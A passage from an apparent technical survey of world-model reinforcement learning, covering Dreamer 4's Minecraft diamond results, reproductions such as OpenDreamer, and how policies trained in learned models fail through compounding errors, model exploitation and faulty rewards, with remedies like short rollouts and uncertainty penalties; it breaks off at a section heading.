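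The comparison included VPT in the version OpenAI trained by imitation alone, and three other policies that learned by cloning. One started from an untrained network and one from Gemma 3, Google's open vision-language model. The third was Dreamer 4 itself just before imagined practice. The figures are the percentages of episodes in which each agent obtained the item:

| Item | VPT | Cloning, untrained network | Cloning, Gemma 3 | Cloning, world model | Dreamer 4 |
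|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 84.3 | 97.3 | 98.5 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 0.0 | 86.5 | 94.1 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
| Stone pickaxe | 0.0 | 53.8 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 0.1 | 26.5 | 46.3 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Iron ingot | 0.1 | 4.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.0 | 0.6 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | None | None | None | None | 0.7 |

The diamond rate of 0.7% is about seven episodes out of 1,000. A difference of seven to none is probably not luck, since chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 1.5% of the time. But the true rate is still uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.3% to 1.4%. Only about one in forty of the episodes that produced an iron pickaxe went on to produce a diamond.

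The iron pickaxe is better evidence because agents made it often enough to measure the success rate. Building the cloned policy on the world model instead of an untrained network raised the rate from 0.6% to 16.9%, and imagined practice then raised it to 29%. Some of the first gain may come from extra data, because the world model trained on all the recordings, while the network that started untrained used only the sequences that completed a task. Still, the world model also beat Gemma 3, which was pretrained with far more data and computation.

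Most of the improvement over plain cloning came from what the network learned by predicting video, before the policy had practised. This partly supports the proposal by Fujimoto and colleagues that a learned model helps mainly through its internal description of the situation. The rollouts were still useful, because practising in them improved the finished cloned policy even with the transformer frozen, and the gain was larger for the harder items.

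Practice also made the agent faster. Among successful episodes, the average time to an iron pickaxe fell from 17.0 to 13.3 minutes, and to a furnace from 16.1 to 11.0. This is expected because optimising a discounted return rewards reaching the goal sooner, whereas cloning also copies the players' detours.

Hafner and colleagues stress that Dreamer 4 did much better than VPT with a hundredth of the data, but a good part of the difference may come from true action labels and a newer training recipe rather than the world model. VPT's policy trained on 270,000 hours of YouTube video, for which a separate network had guessed the actions. The policy also had no task input, so nothing directed it towards a pickaxe. When Hafner's team trained its own cloning network on the contractors' recorded actions, also without a task input, that network made wooden pickaxes in 33.8% of episodes, while VPT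 made none.

Agents that practice in the real game still get further. OpenAI reports that after reinforcement learning in Minecraft, VPT crafted a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes. This training took 194,000 hours of play.

### Playing inside the model

An agent can only learn from imagined rollouts if the model responds correctly to actions that the recorded player did not take. To check this, a person sat down at a mouse and keyboard and tried to complete 16 tasks inside the model's predictions, among them digging a pit, building a wall, riding a boat and looking away from an object and back. The same tasks served for other learned simulators of Minecraft:

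| Model | Frames per second on one H100 | Context | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer 4 | 21 | 9.6 seconds | 14 of 16 |
| Oasis (large) | About 5 | 1.6 seconds | 5 of 16 |
| Oasis (small) | 20 | 1.6 seconds | 0 of 16 |
| Lucid-v1 | 44 | 1.0 second | 0 of 16 |

After the player had placed a few blocks, the large Oasis model filled in large structures that nobody had built. Dreamer 4 showed the wall the player built. In recordings, a few blocks in a row often become a wall, so Oasis made a reasonable prediction of what players tend to do next, but it was wrong about what this player did. An agent practising in such a model could learn that placing three blocks produces a house. Sixteen tasks chosen by Dreamer 4's developers are a small test, but they come closer than FVD to measuring what a policy needs from a world model. The test left out Google DeepMind's Genie 3, whose controls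 are too simple for these tasks.

The team also trained the model on 180 hours of robot recordings, which include failed attempts as well as successes. A model trained only on good grasps would have little basis for predicting a bad one. A person could then steer an imagined arm to pick up objects, flip a bowl or press a ball onto a plate. This experiment shows that the model can simulate real objects in response to a person's commands, but the team reports no robot policy trained inside it.

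### How many recordings need action labels

Most video on the internet comes without a record of the actions behind it. For the robot arm, such video would show hands or other robots moving blocks, without the motor commands. To test how much the missing actions matter, Hafner and colleagues trained the world model on all 2,541 hours of Minecraft video but gave it the actions for only part of the video and a learned placeholder for the rest.

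They then gave the model held-out recordings and the actions taken in them, and compared its predictions for the next 16 frames with the real ones. They scored the predictions with two standard measures of image similarity. PSNR measures the error in each pixel, and SSIM measures how well local patterns match. On the scale below, 0% is the score of a model trained without any actions, and 100% is the score of one trained with all of them.

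| Actions supplied | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 53% | 75% |
| 100 hours | 85% | 100% |
| Overworld only, tested in the Nether and the End | 76% | 80% |

With about 4% of the labels, the model got most or all of the benefit. The last row shows a harder test, in which the model trained on video of the Nether and the End, regions of the game with their own blocks and scenery, but had action labels only from the ordinary world, the Overworld. It still predicted fairly well what actions would do in the other two regions. A model trained without any footage of the Nether did poorly there, so the video was necessary.

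These scores cover 0.8 seconds of prediction and measure only the world model. The team did not train a diamond-seeking agent with 100 hours of action labels. Such an agent would have far fewer recorded actions to imitate, and Dreamer 4's agent learns by imitation before it practices inside the world model. The scores suggest that a world model can be built with fewer action labels, but it is unknown how well an agent trained this way would perform.

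### One round of improvement

Dreamer 4's transformer has a context of 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds, which is six times that of the large Oasis model. If something has been off the screen for longer than that, the model has no record of it and may predict something else in its place. The limit also applies when the agent plays the real game, since the policy head takes its input from the same transformer.

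The model also predicts the inventory unreliably. It usually draws the crafting and furnace menus correctly, but items can be unclear or change from one moment to the next. Crafting an iron pickaxe takes three iron ingots, so if an ingot appears or disappears without cause in a rollout, the policy trains under the wrong rules.

One response to this problem is to keep track of such things outside the video model. *全球首款 ！中国团队把游戏世界模型塞进一张5090，还开源了* (一水, 2026) describes Matrix-Game 4.0, which the Chinese company Skywork AI released in October 2026. A coding agent writes the game's rules as ordinary code, a game engine runs them and tracks health and items, and the video model only generates the images. A visual error then can't change how many items the player holds. But this works only where a person or program can write down the rules. A robot arm, for example, would still have to learn from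 data whether its grip will hold.

People also supplied much of the plan for reaching diamonds. During the test, Dreamer 4 followed a fixed list of 25 instructions: mine 10 logs, craft 20 planks, craft a crafting table, place it, and so on, down to "mine diamond". Its memory covers only 9.6 seconds, so the list in effect keeps track of progress over the hour. These instructions appear to contribute a lot. In an ablation, a cloned policy that used the same world model but had no task input made stone pickaxes in 38.4% of episodes instead of 89.4%, and iron pickaxes in 0.1% instead of 16.9%. The rewards also came from people, through an event log that recorded when a player had mined or crafted each item.

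Because Dreamer 4 never collects new episodes, a better policy cannot lead to a better world model. People also fix the data, the tasks and the learning procedure. Dreamer 4 therefore improves only its policy, and only for one round. To make this a self-improving loop, someone would have to run the trained policy in the game, add the recordings to the data and train the world model again. Hafner and colleagues suggest adding small amounts of corrective online data in future work, along with long-term memory and automatic goal discovery.

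### What reproductions have covered

The Dreamer 4 team did not release its code, according to *Building World Model from Scratch*, klee972's account of rebuilding the world model. Several other people have tried to reimplement it. The most thorough attempt is OpenDreamer, which Diego Martí Monsó, Francesco Sacco and Edward Hu released on 20 July 2026. Reactor, a company that hosts interactive video models, provided the computing power. Martí Monsó also co-invented diffusion forcing.

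According to *OpenDreamer* (2026), a summary of the project by the software company Noqta, the release includes the tokenizer, the dynamics model, and tools for preparing the data and scoring generated video. The world model has 1.6 billion parameters and runs in real time on one GPU. In a browser demonstration, visitors can switch between real Minecraft and the model's version of it. The cloning and reinforcement learning stages were still on the project's to-do list. OpenDreamer therefore supports the claim that the architecture yields a fast, playable simulator, but does not test whether an agent can learn to find diamonds in it.

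Its developers also published what went wrong along the way:

- The first optimiser they tried, LaProp, caused sudden jumps in the loss. Another, Muon, was stable. Comparing the two took about 400 hours of computing on Nvidia B200 processors.
- Videos generated with the latest network weights were poor. A moving average of the weights over training worked much better.
- Decoding video files during training was too slow to keep the processors busy, so the team compressed the whole dataset with the tokenizer beforehand.
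- Some calculations, including the final output of the dynamics model, needed higher numerical precision to keep training stable.

OpenDreamer also differs from Dreamer 4 in that its dynamics model predicts the clean frame but its loss measures errors in the velocity. In Dreamer 4's tests, that combination scored about the same as predicting velocities outright, while Noqta reports that the OpenDreamer team found it considerably more stable. Both findings can be true, because the first concerns video quality and the second concerns training stability.

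Before moving to Minecraft, the team used CoinRun, a simple platform game, to work out how to divide a computing budget $C$ between model size $N$ and data $D$. The best split followed $N \propto C^{0.56}$ and $D \propto C^{0.44}$, so ten times the computing would require a model about 3.6 times as large and about 2.8 times as much data. People did all of this work on the learning procedure by comparing training runs.

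Other reproductions cover different parts of the system. *Dreamer-MC* provides a Minecraft world model that generates video, but not the code to train it. *Dreamer 4 in PyTorch* moves the design from Minecraft to simulated control tasks, and its developers describe it as incomplete. In *MMBench2 World Model Checkpoints*, Hansen and Wang applied Dreamer 4's architecture and its two-stage recipe for the world model to 210 control tasks. They worked at a smaller scale, training a dynamics model with 250 million parameters on 427 hours of recordings.

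Only *Dreamer V4 (from-scratch)* includes every stage through imagined practice, and its published agent has a single task, swinging a ball on a string into a cup. The last stage changes little of the system. The policy and value heads it produces take up 7 megabytes, compared with 507 for the cloned agent, including its world model. None of these releases contains a Minecraft agent trained in imagination, so the diamond result still depends on the original experiment.

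### Other ways to learn Minecraft from video

*Minecraft Agent*, a 2026 project built on the vision-language model Qwen3.5, is one of two later agents that learn from recorded play without practising in a world model. It learned by imitation from more than 200,000 recorded stretches of human play. When shown the last 29 frames, it succeeds in 24.9% of attempts at short tasks, such as mining a given block or killing a given creature within 200 steps. With only three frames, it succeeds in fewer than 16%.

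Pan, a 4-billion-parameter model from the robotics company Pantograph, is closer to reinforcement learning. Alex, one of the company's founders, says it was trained on about 500,000 hours of Minecraft video, roughly 200 times what Dreamer 4 used. Such video doesn't include rewards or actions. Pantograph's *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (2026) describes how the company handled the absence of each.

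Pan takes rewards from what happens later in the same video. If a player ends up in front of a finished wall, a frame of that wall becomes the goal for the minutes before it, and the recording counts as a success at reaching it. This is called hindsight relabelling, and it gives every video a goal without an event log. Pan can then use the pictures alone to learn a value function that estimates the chance that a given goal frame will appear later. Pan also learns which frames tend to come next when a player is pursuing that goal. It uses actions only at the end, from a smaller labelled dataset.

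An agent with a good value function doesn't need long rollouts, because it can choose its next move by estimating which one makes the goal more likely. But that estimate depends on who was playing in the video. A half-built wall is a more promising sign in a skilled builder's video than in a beginner's. Pantograph therefore has the model infer each player's skill and habits from the video so far.

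A person gives Pan a goal as a picture, such as a longer cobblestone wall or a village ahead. Pan can pursue goals it never trained on specifically, whereas Dreamer 4 can only be given tasks from its list of 20. The two have not been evaluated on the same test, so their results don't show whether imagined practice or a value function learned from far more video makes the better agent. Pan, too, works only in Minecraft so far, and Pantograph plans to train larger models on a wider range of environments.

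## How training in a learned model fails, and how to notice

Every imagined rollout contains some errors, like the iron ingots that appear and vanish in Dreamer 4's predictions. Whether they ruin the policy depends on how fast they build up and whether training steers the policy towards them. The usual training curves may not show either problem, because a world model's loss can keep falling while the policy gets worse.

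### Errors that grow along a rollout

Suppose that at each step of a rollout the model has a 1% chance of a serious mistake, such as moving the block when nothing has touched it. The chance of at least one such mistake in $n$ steps is $1 - 0.99^n$:

| Steps | 1 | 15 | 50 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious mistake | 1% | 14% | 39% | 87% |

This treats the steps as independent, but real errors can grow faster because each prediction starts from the one before. After a mistake, the model may be predicting from a situation unlike anything in its training data.

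The model's loss mostly measures predictions one step ahead of real states, so it can look normal even when training is failing. A better test is to give the model the first images of a new episode, then only the recorded actions, and measure its prediction error after 1, 5, 15 and 50 steps.

The usual remedy is to keep rollouts short. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced MBPO, an agent that trains on short rollouts starting from states in the replay buffer. MBPO uses the update rules of soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard agent without a world model.

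Janner and colleagues first derived a lower bound on the policy's real return that was highest for rollouts of zero steps, which means not using the model at all. They had assumed that the model becomes much less accurate as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data. When they measured this effect, it weakened as the model got more data. With the measured rate in the formula, short rollouts can be worthwhile.

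They then compared rollout lengths on a simulated one-legged hopping robot:

| Rollout length | Result |
|---|---|
| Rising from 1 to 15 steps during training | Best |
| 1 step throughout | Most of the benefit |
| 200 steps | Worse than shorter rollouts, although the model was still fairly accurate |
| 500 steps | Too inaccurate for effective learning |

On a four-legged robot, MBPO needed 300,000 real steps to reach the score SAC reached after 3 million. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) builds on MBPO's approach with a method that estimates where the model is reliable and adapts the rollouts accordingly.

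Shorter rollouts make the return estimate depend more on the critic. With DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997 and a constant reward at each step, the first 15 steps account for only about 4% of the return. The critic has to estimate the rest, and it too learns mostly from imagined rollouts.

### Why optimisation finds the model's mistakes

Model exploitation can happen even when the model's errors are random and average out to zero. Suppose 100 grasps each work half the time on the real arm, and the model estimates each one's success rate with random errors of about 10 percentage points. Training in the model favours the grasp with the highest estimate. That estimate will be about 75% on average, although the grasp still works only half the time on the real arm. With 10,000 grasps, the highest estimate will be about 88% on average.

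More optimisation therefore raises the imagined return without raising the real one. The gap between the two is the main sign of exploitation, and it was already visible in Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom experiment.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the real environment. The paper proves that this is almost unavoidable when the agent can vary its policy continuously. The only exceptions are models that rank all policies correctly or give them all the same value. The result holds even if the agent considers only policies close to the best.

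Small reversals may not matter in practice, so the paper also asks when large ones are impossible. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the model's largest error in the probabilities of the next state, for any state and action. No two policies can then be in the wrong order by more than $\varepsilon$ in both the model and reality if

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \le \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

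The left side is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter. If reversals of up to a tenth of the maximum return are acceptable, $\delta$ can be as high as 0.8% with an effective horizon of 15 steps. DreamerV3's discount factor gives a horizon of 333 steps, which lowers the limit to about 0.03%. Few learned models could meet that limit in every state. But the formula describes the worst case, for environments with a finite number of states, and a model that exceeds the limit can still train a good policy.

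Policies can exploit large video models too. Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, trained robot policies from scratch inside learned models. For a humanoid robot lifting a box by its handle, they used a 1.4-billion-parameter model with an architecture based on Dreamer 4's, initially trained on 16.5 hours of recordings. In one exploit, the policy moved the hand into a lifting pose and the box in the model jumped into its grip. In another, the hand stayed at a distance while the box slid towards it. The team then corrected the model over seven rounds, using recordings of these policies on the real robot. After that, the final policy lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts.

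Policies do not exploit the model's errors in every run. Janner and colleagues compared the imagined and real returns of an MBPO policy on the hopping robot and found that they rose together. Across their tasks, the model tended to underestimate the real return. They attribute the lack of exploitation to the short rollouts, which give a policy fewer chances to benefit from errors.

Imagined and real returns have to be measured the same way to be comparable. A Dreamer agent's imagined returns are discounted and start from any recorded moment, while its real score is usually the undiscounted sum of rewards over an episode. A fair check compares the returns predicted at states from a real episode with the discounted sum of the rewards that followed each state.

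### Wrong values and wrong rewards

The policy can also exploit errors in the values assigned to predicted states. Suppose a rollout ends with the gripper underneath the table, where the real arm has never been. The critic has had no real outcomes to learn from there, so its estimate is an extrapolation. If the estimate is too high, the λ-return passes the error back to earlier states, and the policy learns to move the gripper under the table.

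An agent that acts in the real environment will often correct an overestimate of a state's reward by visiting that state and receiving no reward. Underestimates are harder to correct because the policy avoids those states. In offline training, the agent collects no new data that could correct either kind of error.

If the critic's average value drifts away from the returns the agent actually gets, that is a sign its estimates are wrong. Some values are impossible. For example, if a robot arm can earn a reward of 1 only once per attempt, no state can be worth more than 1. DreamerV3 trains the critic partly on recorded rewards, which helps, but only in states the agent has visited.

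A reward predictor can fail in a similar way. If nearly every recorded success shows a closed gripper next to the block, the predictor may give a high reward to any closed gripper near the block, and the policy will learn to hover there. *Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026) describes the same problem in training that adjusts the video model itself. Some generated robot videos received high scores even though they showed the task going wrong.

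The reward labels can also cause failures. When Amigo and colleagues trained a robot dog to push a cube into a goal, they gave a reward of 1 for useful behaviour along the way and 10 for reaching the goal. With short episodes, PPO learned to approach the cube and back away repeatedly, collecting the small rewards.

To find out which part is wrong, a developer can run the reward predictor on real episodes from the current policy. If its predictions match the true rewards but imagined returns are still too high, the error is in the predicted states or the critic. It also helps to count false successes separately, because a low average error can hide a few that the policy will learn to repeat.

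### Lost memory

When part of a scene comes back into view after dropping out of a world model's memory, the model has to generate it without a record of what was there. In Dreamer 4, details drop out of memory after 9.6 seconds off the screen.

When the cube left the camera's view, the robot dog had to remember the cube's position. Amigo and colleagues compared two models on a recording that began with the cube out of sight. In the rollout from a small recurrent model like DreamerV3's, cubes kept appearing from nowhere. Training on such rollouts gives a policy little incentive to search for the real cube.

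This failure barely raises the average prediction error, because in most frames no hidden object is about to reappear. A direct test is to cover an object for 1, 5 and 20 seconds and check whether the model predicts it in the right place when it is uncovered. A longer context or a larger recurrent state can help, but uses more memory and slows rollouts.

### When rollouts make learning worse

In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) tested whether imagined experience helps at all outside the benchmark that made MBPO popular. They ran MBPO and another Dyna-style agent, ALM, with and without imagined rollouts on six tasks from OpenAI Gym and 15 from the DeepMind Control Suite. They did six training runs for each. The two collections contain similar simulated robots and use the same physics engine.

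On the Gym tasks, MBPO did better than SAC, which is the same agent without the model rollouts. On six of the 15 Control Suite tasks, MBPO never did better than random behaviour, while SAC learned all six. On the other nine, MBPO learned more slowly than SAC or about as fast. ALM also failed to improve on six hard Control Suite tasks when it used its rollouts, but did well without them.

Growing error cannot explain this, because MBPO's rollouts in these tests were one step long. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil looked for other causes:

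- **Model error.** They measured the size of the model's error as a percentage of the size of the correct answer. On the Gym tasks it fell well below 25%. On the six failed tasks it stayed above 25%, and on two hopping tasks above 100%, even for data the model had trained on. They tried 174 combinations of settings in 441 runs, and none fixed the problem.
- **A perfect model.** They replaced the learned model with the simulator itself. MBPO then improved on tasks where it had failed, but on four of the six tasks in this test it still did not learn faster than SAC.
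- **Critic errors.** MBPO's value estimates drifted much further than SAC's. Layer normalisation, which keeps a network's outputs within bounds, reduced the drift without making MBPO reliably better than SAC.
- **Too many updates.** MBPO makes 20 updates per real step and SAC makes one. Networks that train for long on changing data can lose their ability to learn. Resetting the actor and critic every 20,000 steps rescued MBPO on two tasks with a four-legged robot, but SAC with the same resets did better on most tasks.

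An accurate model is not enough if the policy and critic can't learn well from its output. The ALM result also comes close to the test that would settle Fujimoto and colleagues' proposal. Both versions of ALM learned a model, but only one trained its policy on the model's rollouts, and that version did worse on these tasks.

The result does not carry over directly to Dreamer. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil point out that DreamerV3 does very well on the Control Suite, but they did not test which of its differences from MBPO and ALM protect it. A developer can find out whether the result applies to a particular agent by training that agent once without rollouts.

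### Strong Pong agents with weak world models

Lu, Xia and colleagues (July 2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, tested how useful a world model is without the agent that trained it. They reproduced DreamerV3, DIAMOND, STORM and two newer agents, TWISTER and Simulus, each with about two hours of play. They then froze each finished world model, trained a new policy inside it from scratch using the agent's own method, and ran that policy in 20 real games. Pong scores range from −21 to 21.

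In a separate experiment, the original agents trained for 50% longer. The world model either kept learning or was frozen when the extra training began.

| Agent | Original policy | New policy from the frozen model | Longer training, model still learning | Longer training, model frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 | 1.0 | −21.0 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 | 20.8 | 11.4 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 | 21.0 | 8.8 |
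| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 | 14.8 | 18.9 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 | 20.4 | 20.0 |

All five new policies lost badly. In a larger test on the 26 Atari100k games, the new policy did worse than the original in 23 games for DreamerV3, 22 each for TWISTER and Simulus, and all 26 for STORM. Lu and colleagues left DIAMOND out of this test because it requires so much computation.

Videos of the predictions suggest that this happened because the models were accurate mainly for play like that of the policies trained with them. The pictures looked consistent when the original policies played inside their own models, but when Lu and colleagues let an independent Pong player choose the actions, balls vanished or reversed in mid-air. In STORM's model, the paddle also did not respond properly to commands.

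The accuracy a model needs therefore depends on its use. In the Dreamer cycle, the model has to be roughly right for a few steps around the current policy's behaviour, until new data arrives to correct it, but a standalone simulator has to be right wherever a new policy might go. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *World Model for Robot Learning* that predictive quality matters only as far as it is useful for action.

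The freezing experiment supports this explanation for DreamerV3 and DIAMOND, which got worse once their models stopped learning. But Simulus improved and STORM barely changed, so constant correction can't be the whole reason. Lu and colleagues trained each original agent only once, on little data, and DreamerV3 was already losing at Pong. Models trained on more data might hold up better, as the corrected model for the humanoid did on its one task.

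A rising score in a self-improving loop therefore does not show that the world model has become a better simulator. The policy may have improved using a model that is useless for any other policy.

Lu and colleagues also tried to repair the models by giving extra weight to the ball's pixels during training. In a common test on fixed recordings, this raised the scores of new policies by 6 to 12 points for four of the five models, but the best still averaged only −1.0. For DreamerV3, one weight helped, but weights ten times larger and ten times smaller gave worse results than no extra weight. A person also had to decide that the ball was the important object.

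### Penalising uncertainty

A policy won't learn to exploit a world model's errors if training doesn't reward it for reaching the states where they occur. World models trained on the same data from different starting weights tend to agree where data is plentiful and disagree where it is scarce. MBPO picks one of its models at random for each step, which makes it harder for the policy to exploit any single model's errors.

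Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, went further and subtracted a penalty from the predicted reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here $u$ estimates the model's error for a given state and action, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty (it is unrelated to the λ in the λ-return). Suppose one grasp has a predicted reward of 0.9 and $u = 0.5$, while another has a predicted reward of 0.7 and $u = 0.1$. With $\lambda = 1$ they score 0.4 and 0.6, so the policy learns the safer grasp.

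If $u$ is never smaller than the true error and $\lambda$ is large enough, the penalised return cannot exceed the real one, so improving it raises a lower bound on the real return. In practice, nobody can compute such a $u$, and people choose $\lambda$. MOPO sets $u$ to the largest spread that any of its models predicts, but this is also high where the world is random. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, later methods of this type usually measure the disagreement between models instead, which reflects missing data.

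In MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues developed at the same time, the rollout moves to a bad final state when the uncertainty passes a threshold. Yu and colleagues argue that a gradual penalty has an advantage over this hard limit, because it lets the policy cross a small uncertain region to reach a better one.

MOPO was tested offline on recordings of simulated robots, with scores scaled so that random behaviour gets about 0 and an expert about 100. Results from three cases show how much performance depends on the recordings. BRAC-v, a method without a world model, penalises departures from the recorded actions.

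| Robot and recordings | MOPO | MBPO, no penalty | BRAC-v | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, varied data from an agent in training | 67.5 | 49.8 | 0.9 | 11.8 |
| Walker, one half-trained policy | 17.8 | 12.7 | 81.3 | 6.6 |
| Hopper, expert data mixed with weaker data | 23.7 | 56.0 | 0.8 | 111.9 |

MOPO did best with varied data. Yu and colleagues suspect that data from a single half-trained policy contains too few different actions for a model to generalise from. With expert recordings of the hopper, plain imitation scored far higher than training in the learned model, with or without the penalty. The penalty appears to have lowered the scores, though they varied a lot between runs.

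*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies MOPO's penalty to training with PPO for real robots. But the uncertainty estimate can be wrong. Amigo and colleagues drew eight predictions for each of 64 recordings of the humanoid and compared their spread with their error. The ratio of spread to error was 0.67 for the large video model and 0.28 for the smaller DreamerV3-type model, which they call "confidently wrong", so a penalty based on the smaller model's spread would have been too weak. Policies trained on that model's rollouts failed every real attempt on all three of the team's robots.

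### Other limits on the policy

Dreamer 4 penalises the agent for departing from the cloned policy, which keeps it near recorded behaviour without an estimate of uncertainty. This approach works well when the recordings already contain good behaviour, as BRAC-v's score on the walker shows, but does worse when the task requires something new. Yu and colleagues took recordings of a simulated cheetah running and rewarded it for jumping as well. The best recorded episode scored 1,809 under the new reward, while BRAC-v scored 871, MBPO 2,971 and MOPO 4,017.

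Explicit cost limits address a different risk: that a policy earns its reward by doing damage. SafeDreamer (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) adds a predictor for costs such as collisions to a Dreamer agent. The agent maximises its return while keeping the expected cost below a set limit. In one version, training multiplies the cost by a weight that rises whenever the policy exceeds the limit. People have to define and label the costs, and a policy can exploit a faulty cost predictor just as it can a faulty reward predictor.

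Hierarchical prediction is meant to limit accumulated error by making fewer predictions. If a high-level model predicts ten steps at a time, it covers 200 steps in 20 predictions. If each prediction has a 1% risk of a serious mistake, the risk of making at least one falls from 87% with 200 predictions to 18% with 20. But long jumps are harder to predict, and if each had a 10% risk, the total would be 88%. A coarse model may also skip the moment when the block slips. Oh lists hierarchical reasoning and long-horizon planning among the major unsolved problems for world models.

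None of these limits guarantees that the training data is sound. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) shows that deliberate changes to a small part of the data can sharply reduce an agent's performance and still be hard to detect.

### What to log in every run

Most of these failures show up in measurements that are easy to record. The measurements should use new episodes from the current policy, because errors on old data can be misleadingly small after the policy has changed.

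| Measurement | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Real return in test episodes, over several training runs | It levels off or falls while the imagined return rises |
| Predicted return minus the discounted rewards that followed, from the same real states | The gap widens during training |
| Prediction error after 1, 5, 15 and 50 steps | One-step error falls but error at the rollout length grows |
| Average and highest critic values | They exceed the largest possible return or drift away from real returns |
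| Predicted and true rewards on real episodes, with false successes counted separately | False successes become more common as the policy improves |
| Error when a hidden object reappears, by how long it was hidden | It jumps beyond a certain delay |
| Spread between several predictions, divided by their actual error | It falls far below 1 |
| Predicted and real costs, such as collisions | Real costs exceed the limit while predicted costs stay below it |
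| Replay ratio, rollout length and share of imagined data | A change in one of them coincides with a change in any row above |

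## Updating the world model as the policy changes

A better policy takes the agent into new situations, and the world model has little data about them. Suppose an early policy for the robot arm holds the block during only 5% of its time steps. A model that learned from its recordings might get 30% of its predictions badly wrong while the gripper holds the block, but only 2% at other times. For this policy, the average error rate is

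$$0.95 \times 2\% + 0.05 \times 30\% = 3.4\%$$

If practice raises the share of time spent holding the block to 60%, the average becomes

$$0.40 \times 2\% + 0.60 \times 30\% = 18.8\%$$

The world model has not changed, but the policy now relies on it mostly where it is least accurate. Some of the model's errors will make the policy's actions look better than they are, and further practice inside the model then leads to model exploitation.

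To keep the world model accurate as the policy changes, developers can repeat the Dreamer cycle. They run the new policy in the real environment, record what happens, refit the model and train the policy in it again. They have to choose how often to refit, how much old data to keep and how much real experience to mix with imagined experience. The first Dreamer's model was small enough to refit after every episode. A video model with billions of parameters can take hours or days to refit, so several recent systems refit once or not at all.

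### DayDreamer on physical robots

In *DayDreamer* (2022), Wu, Escontrela, Hafner and colleagues ran Dreamer on four physical robots without a simulator. One process controlled the robot and recorded its experience while another kept updating the world model and the policy, so the robot did not have to wait for training. Each robot learned from scratch with the same settings.

| Robot | Task | Learning time |
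|---|---|---|
| Four-legged A1 | Roll off its back, stand up and walk | 1 hour |
| UR5 arm | Move objects between two bins, using camera images | 8 hours, reaching 2.5 objects a minute |
| XArm | A similar pick-and-place task | 10 hours, reaching 3.1 objects a minute |
| Small wheeled robot | Drive to a goal, using camera images | 2 hours |

Once the A1 could walk, the team began pushing it. Within ten more minutes of learning, it could withstand the pushes or quickly roll over and get back up. The first hour of recordings contained no pushes, so a fixed model would miss this kind of change. However, the team compared Dreamer with agents that had no world model, not with a version whose model had stopped learning. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the recovery came from updating the model.

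### Practising in video models

The robot systems of 2026 start with much larger networks. Their policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a short sequence of movements, called a chunk. The policy first learns by imitating people's demonstrations. The world model is usually a pretrained video generator that engineers adapted to predict what the cameras would show if the robot carried out a given chunk. According to Hou and colleagues, researchers first used such models to check candidate actions, then used them to train policies, and most recently began updating them together with the policy.

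A video generator doesn't produce rewards, so each system has to get them from somewhere else. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, use two separate networks. A dynamics model predicts the views from several cameras, and a value model estimates how far the task has progressed. The value model learns partly from how much of a recorded episode has passed, and partly from final outcomes of +1 for success and −1 for failure. The advantage of a chunk with $H$ steps is the average value of the predicted images minus the value of the current one:

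$$A = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H} V(\hat{o}_{t+k}) - V(o_t)$$

If the current value is 0.40 and the values of the predicted images average 0.46, the advantage is 0.06. The policy learns to produce each chunk when given that chunk's advantage as an input, so it can train on poor chunks as well as good ones. When the robot acts, the policy receives the highest advantage as that input. Because the advantage is computed from these values, the model doesn't have to predict a whole task through to success or failure, so RISE limits its rollouts to two chunks.

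*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a video model with a single camera view and a small image classifier that detects whether a predicted frame shows success. The paper also tests a larger vision-language model that rates progress from 0 to 10. With these ratings, the policy learned faster at first but ended at about the same level, and the rollouts took about three times as long. Some rollouts start from recorded moments shortly before the policy tends to fail, so the video model does not have to generate the earlier frames.

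In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) added a reward output to the video model itself. They found that existing video models often show a successful grasp when the gripper has narrowly missed, so they trained theirs on near misses as well as successes. In tests on real-robot recordings, the outcome in the generated video matched the true outcome 90% of the time. This fell to 54% without the near misses and to 80% without the reward output. The second drop suggests that learning to predict rewards also improves the video.

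*World-Gymnast* (2026) uses GPT-4o as the judge. Its rollouts begin with one image and an instruction and run for up to 40 steps in WorldGym, a video model pretrained on recordings from many kinds of robot.

WoVR, World-VLA-Loop and World-Gymnast all update the policy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs no critic. It runs several rollouts from the same start and compares each reward with the group's average:

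$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

False successes are especially harmful here. If seven of eight rollouts fail and the model wrongly shows the eighth succeeding, that rollout gets an advantage of about 2.65, while each failure gets about −0.38. The policy then moves strongly towards the rollout that the model got wrong.

### Results on real hardware

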